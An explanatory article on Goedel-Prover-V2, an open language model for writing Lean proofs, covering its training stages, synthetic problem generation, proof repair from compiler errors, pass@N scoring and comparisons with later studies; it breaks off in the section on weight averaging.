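# Goedel-Prover-V2: scaffolded data synthesis and verifier-guided self-correction

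## What Goedel-Prover-V2 is and how it was trained

Goedel-Prover-V2 is a pair of open language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, that write mathematical proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. A team led from Princeton University released the models in July 2025 and described them as the strongest open theorem provers at the time. A user supplies a theorem written in Lean, and the model returns its reasoning followed by a complete proof.

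Language models often write prose proofs that read well but contain a mistake, which takes a mathematician time to find. A computer can check proofs written in Lean. This helps anyone relying on the proof, and it helps the people training the model even more, because they can sort millions of attempts into right and wrong without paying anyone to read them.

### What a Lean check establishes

Here is a small theorem with its proof. It relies on Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

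```lean
theorem add_two (a b : ℝ) (h : a = 2 * b) : a + 2 = 2 * (b + 1) := by
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for real numbers a and b, if a = 2b (the hypothesis, named h), then a + 2 = 2(b + 1). The two lines after "by" are the proof. The command "rw [h]" uses the hypothesis to replace a with 2b, which leaves 2b + 2 = 2(b + 1) to prove, and "ring" proves this by ordinary algebra. Without the "rw" line, Lean rejects the proof and prints an error message showing the unproved equation.

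A formal statement still waiting for its proof has the word "sorry" where the proof should go, and this is the form in which a prover receives its problems. The sample problem on the team's download page, Goedel-LM's *Goedel-Prover-V2-8B*, asks for a proof that x + y = −1 whenever x² + y² = 2x − 4y − 5. (The condition rearranges to (x − 1)² + (y + 2)² = 0, so x must be 1 and y must be −2.)

An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but Lean cannot check whether that statement matches the intended problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, which makes a = b = c = 0 a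 counterexample.

That slip does little harm, since the checker should reject any proof of a false statement. Slips that make a problem easier are worse, because a prover then gets credit for something it did not do. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, found at least three faulty statements among the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements drawn mostly from school competitions. One Olympiad problem from 1983 asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases in which equality holds, but the miniF2F version omits the second part. A 1981 problem defines a function f recursively and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). In miniF2F, the prover has to show only how f(4, y + 1) depends on f(4, y), which is an intermediate step in the solution.

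The checker is software and can also have faults. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that could let a false proof through. For competition problems, though, an error is much more likely to be in the wording of the statement.

### Counting attempts

Goedel-Prover-V2 is a whole-proof generation model, which means it writes a complete proof in one output and Lean checks it afterwards. It can also use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof. The other main family of provers builds a proof step by step. The model proposes a step, Lean returns what is left to prove, and a search algorithm selects which partial proof to extend.

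The model's output is partly random, so one attempt at a theorem may succeed where another fails. Researchers therefore allow N attempts per problem and count the problem as solved if Lean accepts at least one. Pass@N is the share of problems solved this way. In Davis's *Discussion* (2025), a Lean community forum thread about the release, co-author Shange Tang confirmed that V2's attempts run in parallel, so no attempt can use what went wrong in another.

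If a model proves a given theorem in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the model proves a theorem in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one proof in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. At a 1% success rate, the chance is about 28%, and it would take about 300 attempts to reach 95%.

Pass@32 mostly measures how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally. A model that always proves half of the problems in a benchmark and never proves the rest scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@32. A second model that proves each problem in one attempt out of ten scores 10% at pass@1 and about 97% at pass@32. Training can push a model from the second type towards the first, which is why the V2 team averaged model weights.

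In V2's standard mode, an attempt is one whole proof. In self-correction mode, an attempt is a first proof and up to two repairs, so pass@32 allows up to 96 submissions to Lean per problem.

### The first Goedel-Prover

V2's training recipe developed from that of an earlier model from much the same group. In February 2025 there were few Lean proofs to learn from, but many mathematics problems in ordinary language. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) took about 930,000 such problems, most of them from an open collection called Numina, and used two formalizers (models that translate a problem into a Lean statement) to produce 1.64 million formal statements without proofs.

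The team used expert iteration to collect proofs. They sampled 16 proofs for each statement from DeepSeek's existing open prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, checked them all in Lean, and kept one accepted proof for each statement solved. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to reproduce given examples, in this case the accepted proofs. The resulting prover could solve some statements that the previous one could not. The team added its new proofs to the training set and trained the next prover on the larger set, starting again from the same base model each time.

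They ran eight rounds of sampling and checking proofs. The number of proofs for their own formalized statements rose from 72,400 in the first round to 915,700 in the eighth, partly because they kept adding statements. At full scale, sampling took six hours on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and checking took ten hours on 8,000 CPUs. Checking used roughly ten CPU-seconds per proof, little enough that they could discard most attempts.

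The finished model solved 57.6% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@32, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 formal statements from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solved 7 problems at pass@512. The team first counted eight, but dropped one after learning in a discussion with the benchmark's creators that its statement was mistranslated.

This model had two weaknesses that bear on V2. It wrote each proof without seeing Lean's error messages, so it could not use them to revise, and reinforcement learning helped it little when it was allowed many attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, is rewarded for those that succeed (here, proofs that Lean accepts), and is trained to make the rewarded kinds of output more likely. This raised the score at pass@32 to 60.5%, but at pass@3200 the gain over the plain fine-tuned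 model was only 0.4 percentage points. The model also came to use "try", a command that lets a proof continue whether or not a step has worked, about five times per proof, up from 1.5. Lin and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the model's attempts too similar, so that extra attempts added little.

### Who made V2, and when it came out

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has twenty authors, from Princeton, NVIDIA, Tsinghua University, Stanford, Meta, Amazon, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Peking University. According to notes in the paper, the Amazon employees did the work independently of their employer, and all experiments took place outside Meta. The first author is Yong Lin, a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton, and the last is Chi Jin, a Princeton professor who works on reinforcement learning and game theory. Both are among the ten authors marked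 as core contributors. The acknowledgements call the project "a close collaborative effort by all authors", and there is no basis for crediting the design to Jin alone. Jin presented the work in a talk on October 22, 2025, subtitled "The Strongest Open-Source Theorem Prover to Date", according to a Rutgers University seminar notice (DIMACS, *Goedel-Prover-V2*, 2025).

The models came out before the paper. On July 16, 2025, forum members were discussing Yong Lin's announcement of the release. The team wrote on Goedel-LM's download page that it was releasing the model early to help other open projects, including those preparing for that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It also released MathOlympiadBench, a new benchmark of 360 olympiad-level problems with human-checked formal statements. The code followed by July 22 and the paper by August 6. Some results changed between the download page and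 the paper; the 8-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F at pass@32, for example, went from 83.0% to 84.6%. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) was published in peer-reviewed form at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Both models write proofs for Lean 4.9, which was already an old version when they were released. Within days of the release, one forum member wondered what it would cost to retrain them for a newer version, and in December another asked whether the team planned to support recent versions.

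### The training stages

The team built V2 from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two general-purpose open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained both with the same sequence of steps.

The team first ran two existing provers, the 7-billion and 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, on a large set of formal statements and built an initial training set from the finished proofs. They then fine-tuned the Qwen models on this set, which produced provers that could write whole proofs.

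The second stage taught the model to repair failed proofs. Each repair example consists of a failed proof, Lean's error messages and a corrected version. Lin and colleagues generated these examples partly with their own stage-one models and partly with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which needed 144 H100 processors. They added the examples to the first training set and fine-tuned again. Then, for the first time in the training, they averaged the fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's to recover some of the variety lost in fine-tuning.

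In the third stage, the team used the averaged model to create training material through scaffolded data synthesis, which generates easier problems from those the prover had failed on and harder variants of those it had solved. The team then did more fine-tuning and another round of averaging.

The last training stage was reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). On half of the inputs the model had to write a whole proof, and on the other half it had to make the first repair of a failed one. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 46,000 different inputs and the larger model on somewhat more, and each went through its set once. The model made eight attempts at each input, and training compared each attempt with the average of its group. For example, if an accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, and Lean accepts two of the eight,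 the average is 0.25. The two successes then score +0.75 and the six failures −0.25, and training shifts the model towards the successes. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the group provides no training signal. The team therefore skipped inputs on which every attempt failed, and also those with a success rate above 75%, which left inputs with one to six successes out of eight. A final round of model averaging produced the released models.

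DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B is the larger model in the headline comparisons, but it also generated proofs for the first stage of V2's training and repairs for the second. Goedel-Prover-V2 reports that its 8-billion-parameter model outperforms this model, which is 80 times its size. That ratio describes the compute needed to run the finished models. Training the 8-billion-parameter model also required, among other things, running the 671-billion-parameter one on a large scale.

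A student can still outperform its teacher, because it trains only on proofs that Lean has verified. If the teacher proves a theorem once in thirty attempts, the training set includes only the correct proof. After enough such examples, the student may prove theorems of that kind most of the time. But copying cannot supply proofs of theorems that the teacher never proved. For those, the team relied on the third and fourth stages, which used V2's own attempts and made no further use of the DeepSeek models.

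## Generating training problems of the right difficulty

A prover learns almost nothing from problems it never solves and little from those it always solves, so Goedel-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning stage used only problems that the model solved in one to six of its eight attempts.

Whether a problem gets through this filter depends heavily on how hard it is for the model. These figures assume that the attempts are independent:

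| Model's success rate on the problem | Chance of one to six successes in eight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 95% | 6% |

The lower limit is unavoidable because eight failures give GRPO nothing to compare, but the upper limit is a choice. Seven successes in eight produce as much total signal as one in eight, but when only one attempt succeeds, that proof scores 0.875 above the group's average, and training mostly pushes the model towards something it rarely manages. With seven successes, the strongest push is away from one failure on a problem the model can already solve. DAPO, the published method from which the team took this kind of filtering, drops only groups that all fail or all succeed. Lin and colleagues tightened the upper limit because they saw that difficulty significantly affected training, though they give no figures for this.

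The exact version of GRPO seems to matter less, since the team tried several popular ones and saw no significant differences. Their version doesn't divide each score by the spread of rewards in the group, as the original method does. It also penalizes outputs that approach the 24,000-token limit.

Fine-tuning on accepted proofs has a similar problem. An unsolved statement adds no proof to the training set, and a very easy one adds a proof much like thousands already there. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training signal from formalized problems as sparse, because a large share of attempts produce no proof. Human-written problems also come at whatever difficulty their authors chose. Lin and colleagues turned to scaffolded data synthesis when improvement on human-written problems levelled off, according to the abstract of the ICLR version of *Goedel-Prover-V2*.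 They made new problems by extracting theorems from failed Lean proofs and by asking a language model to write problems in ordinary language.

### Theorems from failed proofs

Lean proofs usually introduce intermediate claims with the "have" command. An attempt can fail because of one such claim even when the rest of the plan is sound. Lean's "extract_goal" command prints whatever remains to be proved at a given point, together with the hypotheses available there, as a standalone theorem.

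Here is an illustrative example, which does not come from the paper. Suppose a model has to prove that a² + b² is at least 2 whenever a + b = 2, and writes this:

```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : 2 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h1 : a * b ≤ 1 := by
    linarith
  have h2 : (a + b) ^ 2 = 4 := by
    rw [h]
    norm_num
  nlinarith [h1, h2]
```

The plan is good. Since (a + b)² = 4, the sum a² + b² equals 4 − 2ab, and this is at least 2 if ab is at most 1. But Lean rejects the proof, because "linarith" handles only linear inequalities and cannot show that ab is at most 1. Running "extract_goal" at that point gives a new formal statement:

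```lean
theorem extracted (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  sorry
```

This is easier than the original theorem because it is only one part of the argument. It is true because (a − b)² is never negative. If the prover learns to prove statements like this one, it has a better chance of proving the original.

The method takes little extra work. The extracted theorem is already in Lean, so nobody has to translate it, and the prover has already produced the failed attempts. However, the method can only extract claims that the prover made in those attempts, and some of those claims are false.

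### Why the training set includes negations

Suppose the model had claimed that a is at least 1. That is false, since a could be 0 and b could be 2, and no number of attempts would produce a proof. The team cannot know in advance which extracted statements have this defect, so they add the negation of each one to the training data as well. Lin and colleagues illustrate negation with the false theorem that 4 is prime:

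```lean
theorem fourIsPrime (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4) : a.Prime := by sorry

theorem fourIsPrimeNeg : ¬ ∀ (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4), a.Prime := by sorry
```

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∀ means "for all", so the second theorem is that not every natural number equal to 4 is prime. The "not" has to go in front of the whole statement, including its variables and hypotheses. In the example with a + b = 2, the correct negation is that a is not always at least 1, and a single counterexample proves it. If the "not" applied only to the conclusion, the statement would be that a is always less than 1, which is also false.

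Either a statement or its negation is true, so each pair gives the prover something true to work on, though the true one may still be too hard to prove. The authors say they use negations to train the model to recognize both true and false propositions. Negations also help sort unsolved statements, because a proof of the negation shows that the original statement was false rather than difficult.

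### Problems written by a language model

In the informal pipeline, the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B writes new problems in ordinary language. It first tries to solve the original problem, also in ordinary language, and its solution is included in the prompt for new problems. If the prover has not solved the original, Qwen3-32B is told to write simpler problems that would help a student build up to it. Each must reflect a core step in the solution and make sense without the original. If the prover has solved the original, Qwen3-32B is told to write at least ten variants that are no easier.

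The prompt for variants suggests changing the numbers, replacing a real variable with a complex number or a matrix, or substituting a more complicated expression for a variable. In one of its examples, the original problem concerns positive numbers a, b and c with a + b + c = 1. The variant has positive x, y and z with xy + yz + zx = xyz. Dividing by xyz turns this condition into 1/x + 1/y + 1/z = 1, so the new problem is the old one with a = 1/x, b = 1/y and c = 1/z, and the prover has to find this substitution.

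Some of the suggested changes add very little difficulty. If the original problem is to prove that f(x) is never negative, one suggested variant is to prove the same of f(x)·(x − b)², which follows immediately from the original because a square is never negative. But the prompt includes an instruction not to overcomplicate things, and a small increase in difficulty may be right for a prover near the limit of its ability.

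Lin and colleagues asked Qwen for many problems in a single output because this made the problems more varied. When they asked for one problem at a time, Qwen often produced nearly the same problem again.

Each new problem then goes through these steps:

1. The formalizer translates it into Lean twice.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, checks each translation three times, and a majority vote decides whether it matches the problem. The team keeps at most one translation per problem.
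3. Qwen3-32B judges the Lean statement four times, each time for both correctness and difficulty. A strict majority, at least three of the four, decides correctness. The team discards a statement as too easy only if all four judgments agree.
4. The team removes exact duplicates.

If the vote finds a statement incorrect, the team discards it but adds its negation to the dataset.

The unanimity rule protects hard problems but lets in many easy ones. If the four judgments were independent and each had a 30% chance of wrongly calling a hard problem easy, the pipeline would lose fewer than 1% of hard problems. If each also recognized an easy problem 80% of the time, the pipeline would remove only 41% of easy problems. This seems a reasonable trade, since an easy problem wastes some computing time while a discarded hard problem is lost. However, the judgments are not really independent, because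 all four come from the model that wrote the problem, so a misconception could affect every vote.

The judging prompt lists inequalities with an easy sum-of-squares proof as too simple, which would probably exclude the extracted theorem about ab. Lin and colleagues don't describe such a difficulty filter for the formal pipeline.

Errors by the judges cannot put an invalid proof into the training set, because Lean still checks every proof. They can only waste computing time or remove good problems.

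### The formalizer

The informal pipeline depends on translation into Lean, which the team had reason to worry about. People checked a sample of unsolved statements from existing Lean datasets, such as the one the team had built for the first Goedel-Prover, and found that over 80% were wrongly formalized. So most of the statements that looked too hard for the prover were bad translations, and writing easier versions of them would have been largely a waste of time.

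The figure applies to unsolved statements, not to whole datasets. Bad statements are more common among the unsolved ones because many are false and so can't be proved. Suppose 20 statements in 100 are false and the prover solves 76 of the 80 sound ones. Then 20 of the 24 unsolved statements (83%) are false, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. This share rises as the prover improves, which is another reason for a team with a strong prover to invest in formalization.

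Lin and colleagues trained a new formalizer, Goedel-Formalizer-V2. They began with 50,000 formalized statements from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each with the reasoning that led to it, and then used expert iteration. In each round they kept only the translations that Lean could parse and that a language model judged faithful to the original. The judging prompt includes an example of an unfaithful translation, in which the problem is an inequality for positive a, b, c and d, but the Lean version leaves out the condition that they are positive.

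Two other examples in the same prompt are hard to reconcile. In one, the problem is to find the second point where a parabola crosses the x-axis, and the Lean version is to prove that the parabola crosses at x = 3. The prompt labels this translation appropriate. In the other, the problem is to find the equation of a line, and the Lean version is to prove that the relevant points lie on 2x + 2y − 7 = 0. The prompt labels this translation inappropriate, partly because it gives away the answer, but the parabola translation does too.

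On 300 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, the new formalizer produced translations that passed for 228 (76%), compared with 161 (54%) for the Kimina project's formalizer. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they judged whether a translation passed. If they used the same language-model judge as in training, the comparison favours their own formalizer, which they had trained on translations that this judge accepted. The gap of 67 problems is still large, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to their formalizer's reasoning before it translates.

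### Self-play and subgoals

Other teams had already generated problems to suit their provers. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) train one model to play two roles, a prover and a "conjecturer" that proposes new theorems. They train the conjecturer on its earlier proposals that the current prover could barely prove. As the prover improves, the proposals should get harder. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the two roles as cooperative, unlike the opposing players in game self-play.

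In V2, the model that writes the problems, Qwen3-32B, is never trained. The prover's results determine only whether it receives the prompt for simpler problems or the one for harder variants. This controls difficulty more crudely than training the model would, but it may be safer. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) says that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting statements are diverse, and that training can become unstable because the data keeps changing. A fixed model working from a wide range of existing problems should be less prone to both problems. However, it never learns which of its "simpler" problems were still too hard.

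Researchers usually split a theorem into subgoals to prove that theorem rather than to create training problems. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), for example, describes a system that first asks Goedel-Prover-V2 for a direct proof and breaks the theorem into parts only if that fails. The V2 team also tried using "extract_goal" to prove theorems when testing the finished model. They proved an unsolved step separately and then put its proof back in place.

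DeepSeek's prover uses subgoals both to build proofs and as training problems. Ren and colleagues had a large general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, write an outline of a proof in Lean with "sorry" in place of the details. A 7-billion-parameter prover then filled in each gap, which gave complete proofs of hundreds of problems that it could not solve as a whole. They also added the subgoals to the training problems, in one version with the earlier subgoals as hypotheses and in another without them. Goedel-Prover-V2's formal pipeline is similar, but it takes subgoals from the prover's own failed attempts instead of a larger model's plan.

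### The missing experiment

The authors list scaffolded data synthesis as one of three innovations behind V2's results, but the August 2025 paper has no experiment that removes only the scaffolded data. Its experiments on individual components cover repair, the length of reinforcement learning and model averaging. It also does not report how many synthetic problems the team added, or scores from just before and after adding them. The abstract of the ICLR version gives no separate result for the synthetic data either.

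A before-and-after comparison would not show whether the synthetic problems helped, because the model also received more training at that stage. A fair test would train a second copy of the model on the same number of new proofs, all for human-written problems translated by the new formalizer, and keep every later step the same. Unless the training data for both copies used the new formalizer, gains from better translation could be mistaken for gains from the synthetic problems.

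Dong and Ma report that STP proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook dataset, compared with a previous best of 13.1% from expert iteration. This is some indirect evidence that problems near the limit of a prover's ability can be valuable, though STP generates them differently from Goedel-Prover-V2.

In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used V2's formalizer and 32-billion-parameter prover to build a training set. With two attempts per problem, they obtained verified proofs for 28.1% of about 850,000 problems. They then had Qwen models write simpler variants of failed problems, each aimed at the type of Lean error involved. Lean accepted proofs for 79.2% of the 331,069 variants, which roughly doubled the number of verified proofs. Simplifying failed problems can therefore produce a lot of training data, though V2's yield may have been lower because its prompts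 do not take the type of Lean error into account. We also cannot infer from a high yield how much the extra proofs help on harder problems, since a variant can be easy to prove because it leaves out the step that made the original hard.

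## Repairing failed proofs and averaging models

In self-correction mode, Goedel-Prover-V2 gets up to two chances to fix a proof that Lean has rejected. The failed proof that a² + b² is at least 2 whenever a + b = 2, which supplied an easier theorem for training, can also illustrate a repair. Lean rejects it at the claim that ab is at most 1, with a message along these lines:

```
linarith failed to find a contradiction
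a b : ℝ
h : a + b = 2
a✝ : a * b > 1
⊢ False
```

To prove that ab is at most 1, "linarith" assumes the opposite, that ab is greater than 1, and looks for a contradiction. The message lists everything it had to work with, which was only that assumption and a + b = 2. The first proof did establish that (a + b)² = 4, but one step too late. A successful repair could move this step up and add the fact that (a − b)² is never negative:

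```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : 2 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h2 : (a + b) ^ 2 = 4 := by
    rw [h]
    norm_num
  have h1 : a * b ≤ 1 := by
    nlinarith [h2, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
  nlinarith [h1, h2]
```

Subtracting (a − b)² from (a + b)² leaves 4ab, so 4ab is at most 4. The rest of the plan is unchanged.

If Lean rejected this version too, the model would receive the new error messages and have one more try. For each repair, the model receives its earlier reasoning, the failed proof and the error messages. Lin and colleagues limit the first attempt to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and the whole sequence to 40,000, so a first attempt that reaches its limit leaves at most 10,000 tokens for both repairs.

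### How the team trained repair

The team fine-tuned the model on examples of repaired proofs, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Half of the reinforcement learning inputs were for first repairs, each containing a theorem, a failed attempt by the fine-tuned model and the resulting error message. The team rewarded repairs in the same way as whole proofs, so it could train both skills with the same algorithm.

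The team also explored training on complete sequences of attempts and letting the model call Lean as a tool while it worked. Training on sequences caused engineering problems, and the early versions remained immature. Tool use required the model to follow a strict protocol in the middle of long Lean code, which was hard for models of this size. As a result, reinforcement learning gave the model no practice at repairing a proof a second time, although the finished model does this.

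Lin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits repair because it mainly improves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and each failed proof gets only one repair per round, whereas a problem gets many first proofs. Between steps 60 and 90 of reinforcement learning, pass@32 kept rising in self-correction mode but levelled off in standard mode. The team attributes this to having too few good examples of repair in the fine-tuning data. Such examples are scarce in general. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) notes that public Lean datasets consist almost entirely of valid proofs, and describes a way to create more failed proofs by deliberately breaking correct ones.

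### Taking away the error messages

The team extended the model's context to 128,000 tokens, allowed five revisions instead of two, and tested how much each part of the input helps. They ran the model on miniF2F at pass@32 with the full input, without the error messages, and without the reasoning from earlier attempts. Removing the error messages lowered the score significantly, and removing the reasoning lowered it slightly.

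The full version averaged 92.7%, compared with 92.2% for standard mode at pass@8192, a difference of about one problem out of 244. The saving in computation is more impressive. The full version used up to about 4 million tokens per problem (32 attempts of up to 128,000 tokens), whereas standard mode used up to about 246 million (8,192 attempts of up to 30,000). This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, since standard mode had already reached 92.2% at pass@4096.

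The experiment shows that a model given its own failed proof does better if it also has the error message. It might do better still by starting again without the failed proof, but none of the three versions tests this.

### Repair against more attempts

Comparing the two modes at the same pass@N gives repair an advantage, because each repair uses computation that could generate a fresh proof instead. With repair, the 32-billion-parameter model scores 90.4% at pass@32. In standard mode, it scores 88.1% at pass@32, 89.8% at pass@64 and 90.5% at pass@128.

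Repair does better than standard mode if we match the maximum number of tokens. Thirty-two repair attempts of 40,000 tokens use about as many tokens as 43 standard attempts of 30,000, and standard mode scores below repair's 90.4% even with 64 attempts. The two are roughly tied if we match the number of proofs that Lean checks. Repair submits at most 96 proofs, and standard mode should score a little over 90% with 96 attempts. Both pass@32 scores have a reported uncertainty of more than half a percentage point, so a gap this small isn't meaningful.

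The larger budgets are a bit more favourable to repair. This table gives standard mode four times as many attempts, which is more proofs than self-correction mode can submit:

| Attempts with repair | Score with repair | Standard mode, same number of attempts | Standard mode, four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.4% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| 64 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| 128 | 91.9% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
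| 256 | 92.3% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| 512 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

Repair scores higher in every row except the first, but only by about one problem, and all the rows use the same 244 problems. The 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover, which Leang and colleagues trained partly on V2's proofs, reaches the top score of 92.6% without repair, using 1,024 independent attempts.

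These budgets are upper limits. An attempt that succeeds immediately needs no repair, and a short proof uses far fewer than 30,000 tokens. Counting the tokens each mode actually used would give a more accurate comparison.

### When a failed proof gets in the way

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, directly compared repairing a failed proof with starting again. They used the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B, with extended reasoning turned off, and the specialized prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and trained neither further. For each of 167 hard miniF2F problems (137 for the DeepSeek model), they held one failed proof constant and varied what they showed the model before it tried again. The model had four tries under each condition, and a problem counted as solved if any try succeeded.

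| Added to the instruction to write a correct proof | Qwen, solved of 167 | DeepSeek, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the model's own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, own failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice and error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

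Showing a model its own failed proof lowered its scores substantially. One likely reason is that the models copied the proof. The DeepSeek model reproduced it exactly in 61% of its tries, and Qwen in 17%. Replacing it with a failed proof of a different theorem almost eliminated copying of the original, and the scores recovered. This rules out the explanation that any broken Lean code would distract the model equally, but it does not prove that copying caused the failures.

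For Qwen, the error message made up for most of the harm. It raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40, while messages from other problems raised it to only 26 or 27. This fits V2's experiment, in which removing the messages hurt performance. But 40 is still no better than the 45 that Qwen solved by starting fresh with no feedback.

Li and Li also let the models make up to 64 attempts, on 11 problems per model with ten runs for each problem. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when its prompt included its recent failures and their error messages, and in 62.8% when it started afresh each time. With so few problems, the uncertainty interval for this difference includes zero. The DeepSeek result was clearer, with 24.5% for repair and 75.3% for fresh starts. Repair did no better when Li and Li gave both methods equal numbers of tokens, because a repair prompt averaged more than 9,000 tokens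 and a fresh one fewer than 150. On the measure most favourable to repair, which counts only the tokens that the models wrote, Qwen's two methods were equal at 20,000 tokens and DeepSeek still did worse with repair at 5,000.

These results may not carry over to Goedel-Prover-V2. Li and Li prompted their models to repair proofs, whereas V2 was trained to do so on thousands of examples, which should have discouraged it from copying rejected proofs. Version mismatches also affected the results. Most of the harm to Qwen came from 50 problems on which the failed proof used obsolete Lean 3 syntax. The DeepSeek model was trained on an older version of Mathlib and may not have learned the new names of the theorems it tried to use, in which case error messages would have helped little. The study is good evidence that repair does not work automatically, but it does not measure how well V2 repairs proofs.

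Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, added a trained repair model to a small prover that builds proofs step by step, and tested it on 1,990 theorems. With five candidates per step, allowing one repair of each failed candidate raised the share of theorems proved from 29.9% to 33.5%, and allowing three raised it only to 34.0%. But one repair also increased the average time per theorem from 116 to 192 seconds. Eight candidates without repair took 201 seconds and proved 34.8%, so extra candidates were at least as good as repair at about the same running time. The small gain from later repairs suggests that V2 would prove few additional theorems if it allowed more than two repairs, though repairing a single step is a much narrower task than repairing a whole proof.

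Repair looks better on unfinished proofs from working mathematics projects. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 of these and found that up to 16 rounds of repair using error messages beat 32 independent attempts. Such projects contain their own definitions and theorems, so an error message may give a model information it could not have guessed, however many times it started again.

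### More training on repair

The best evidence about V2 itself comes from *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026), which trained the 32-billion-parameter model further on repair and tested it on 660 Putnam problems with 256 proofs per problem. The further-trained model solved 110, compared with 41 for the original model in standard mode.

The first training examples for proof repair paired one of the model's failed proofs with one of its correct proofs of the same theorem. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of how to get from the failed proof to the correct one. Later examples came from the model's own successful repairs. The error messages appear inside the proof, next to the lines that caused them. In a test on a smaller prover, this worked better than listing them at the end.

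When solving a problem, the model can write a new proof or repair any earlier failed proof. A second network, trained to estimate which option is most promising, guides this choice. Each repair uses only the latest failed proof and its messages, so unlike in V2's own method, the input does not grow with every round.

To test whether additional training would improve the model even without repair, Li and colleagues trained another copy of V2 on 43,000 directly solved problems, about twice as many examples as the repair model received. This copy solved 44 Putnam problems, three more than the original. The gain to 110 therefore came from repair and the search built around it, not simply from more training.

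Another of their experiments separates the effect of the search method from that of the extra training. With 64 proofs per problem, the original V2 solved 32 Putnam problems by writing a fresh proof each time. When it chose at random between fresh proofs and repairs, it solved 46, and after the extra training it solved 63. So repair helped even before the extra training, with the same number of checked proofs. On miniF2F, however, the random mixture did not help the original model (84.0%, against 84.4% for fresh proofs).

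Problem difficulty may explain this. Li and colleagues point out that a repair is the better use of an attempt only if it is more likely to succeed than a fresh proof. On most miniF2F problems, a fresh proof has a good chance of succeeding, so repair can add little. Of the 38 miniF2F problems that the original model had failed to solve in 64 attempts, the repair-trained model solved 4 with fresh proofs alone and 10 with guided search.

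Repair also takes less compute here than in Li and Li's experiments. With 256 proofs per Putnam problem, the repair-trained model with random search used about 986 million tokens and solved 104 problems, while the original model used about 979 million and solved 41. More than half of the repair model's tokens were input, which takes less compute to process than output.

Some of the advantage may come from a version mismatch. Li and colleagues used Lean 4.15, while V2 writes for Lean 4.9, and the original model scored about five points lower on miniF2F at 64 attempts than Lin and colleagues report. Error messages are especially useful to a model that keeps using outdated names. But the control model also trained on proofs that the newer version accepts, and it hardly improved, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the main explanation.

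Even the trained model very rarely repairs some types of error. On the hard miniF2F problems, it fixed 4% of the errors in which Lean "failed to synthesize" something it needed to infer, but fewer than 0.1% of "linarith" failures like the example above. When "linarith" fails on a hard problem, the claim may be false or its proof may need a new idea, and the error message doesn't help with either problem.

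### Averaging the weights

Repair depends on the accuracy of individual attempts, while sampling many first proofs depends on their variety. Lin and colleagues found that the later stages of both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning increased accuracy but reduced variety, raising pass@1 and lowering pass@32.

Suppose a model proves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After further training, it proves one in 90% of its attempts and never proves the other. Its pass@1 score rises from 10% to 45%, but its pass@32 score falls from about 97% to 50%.

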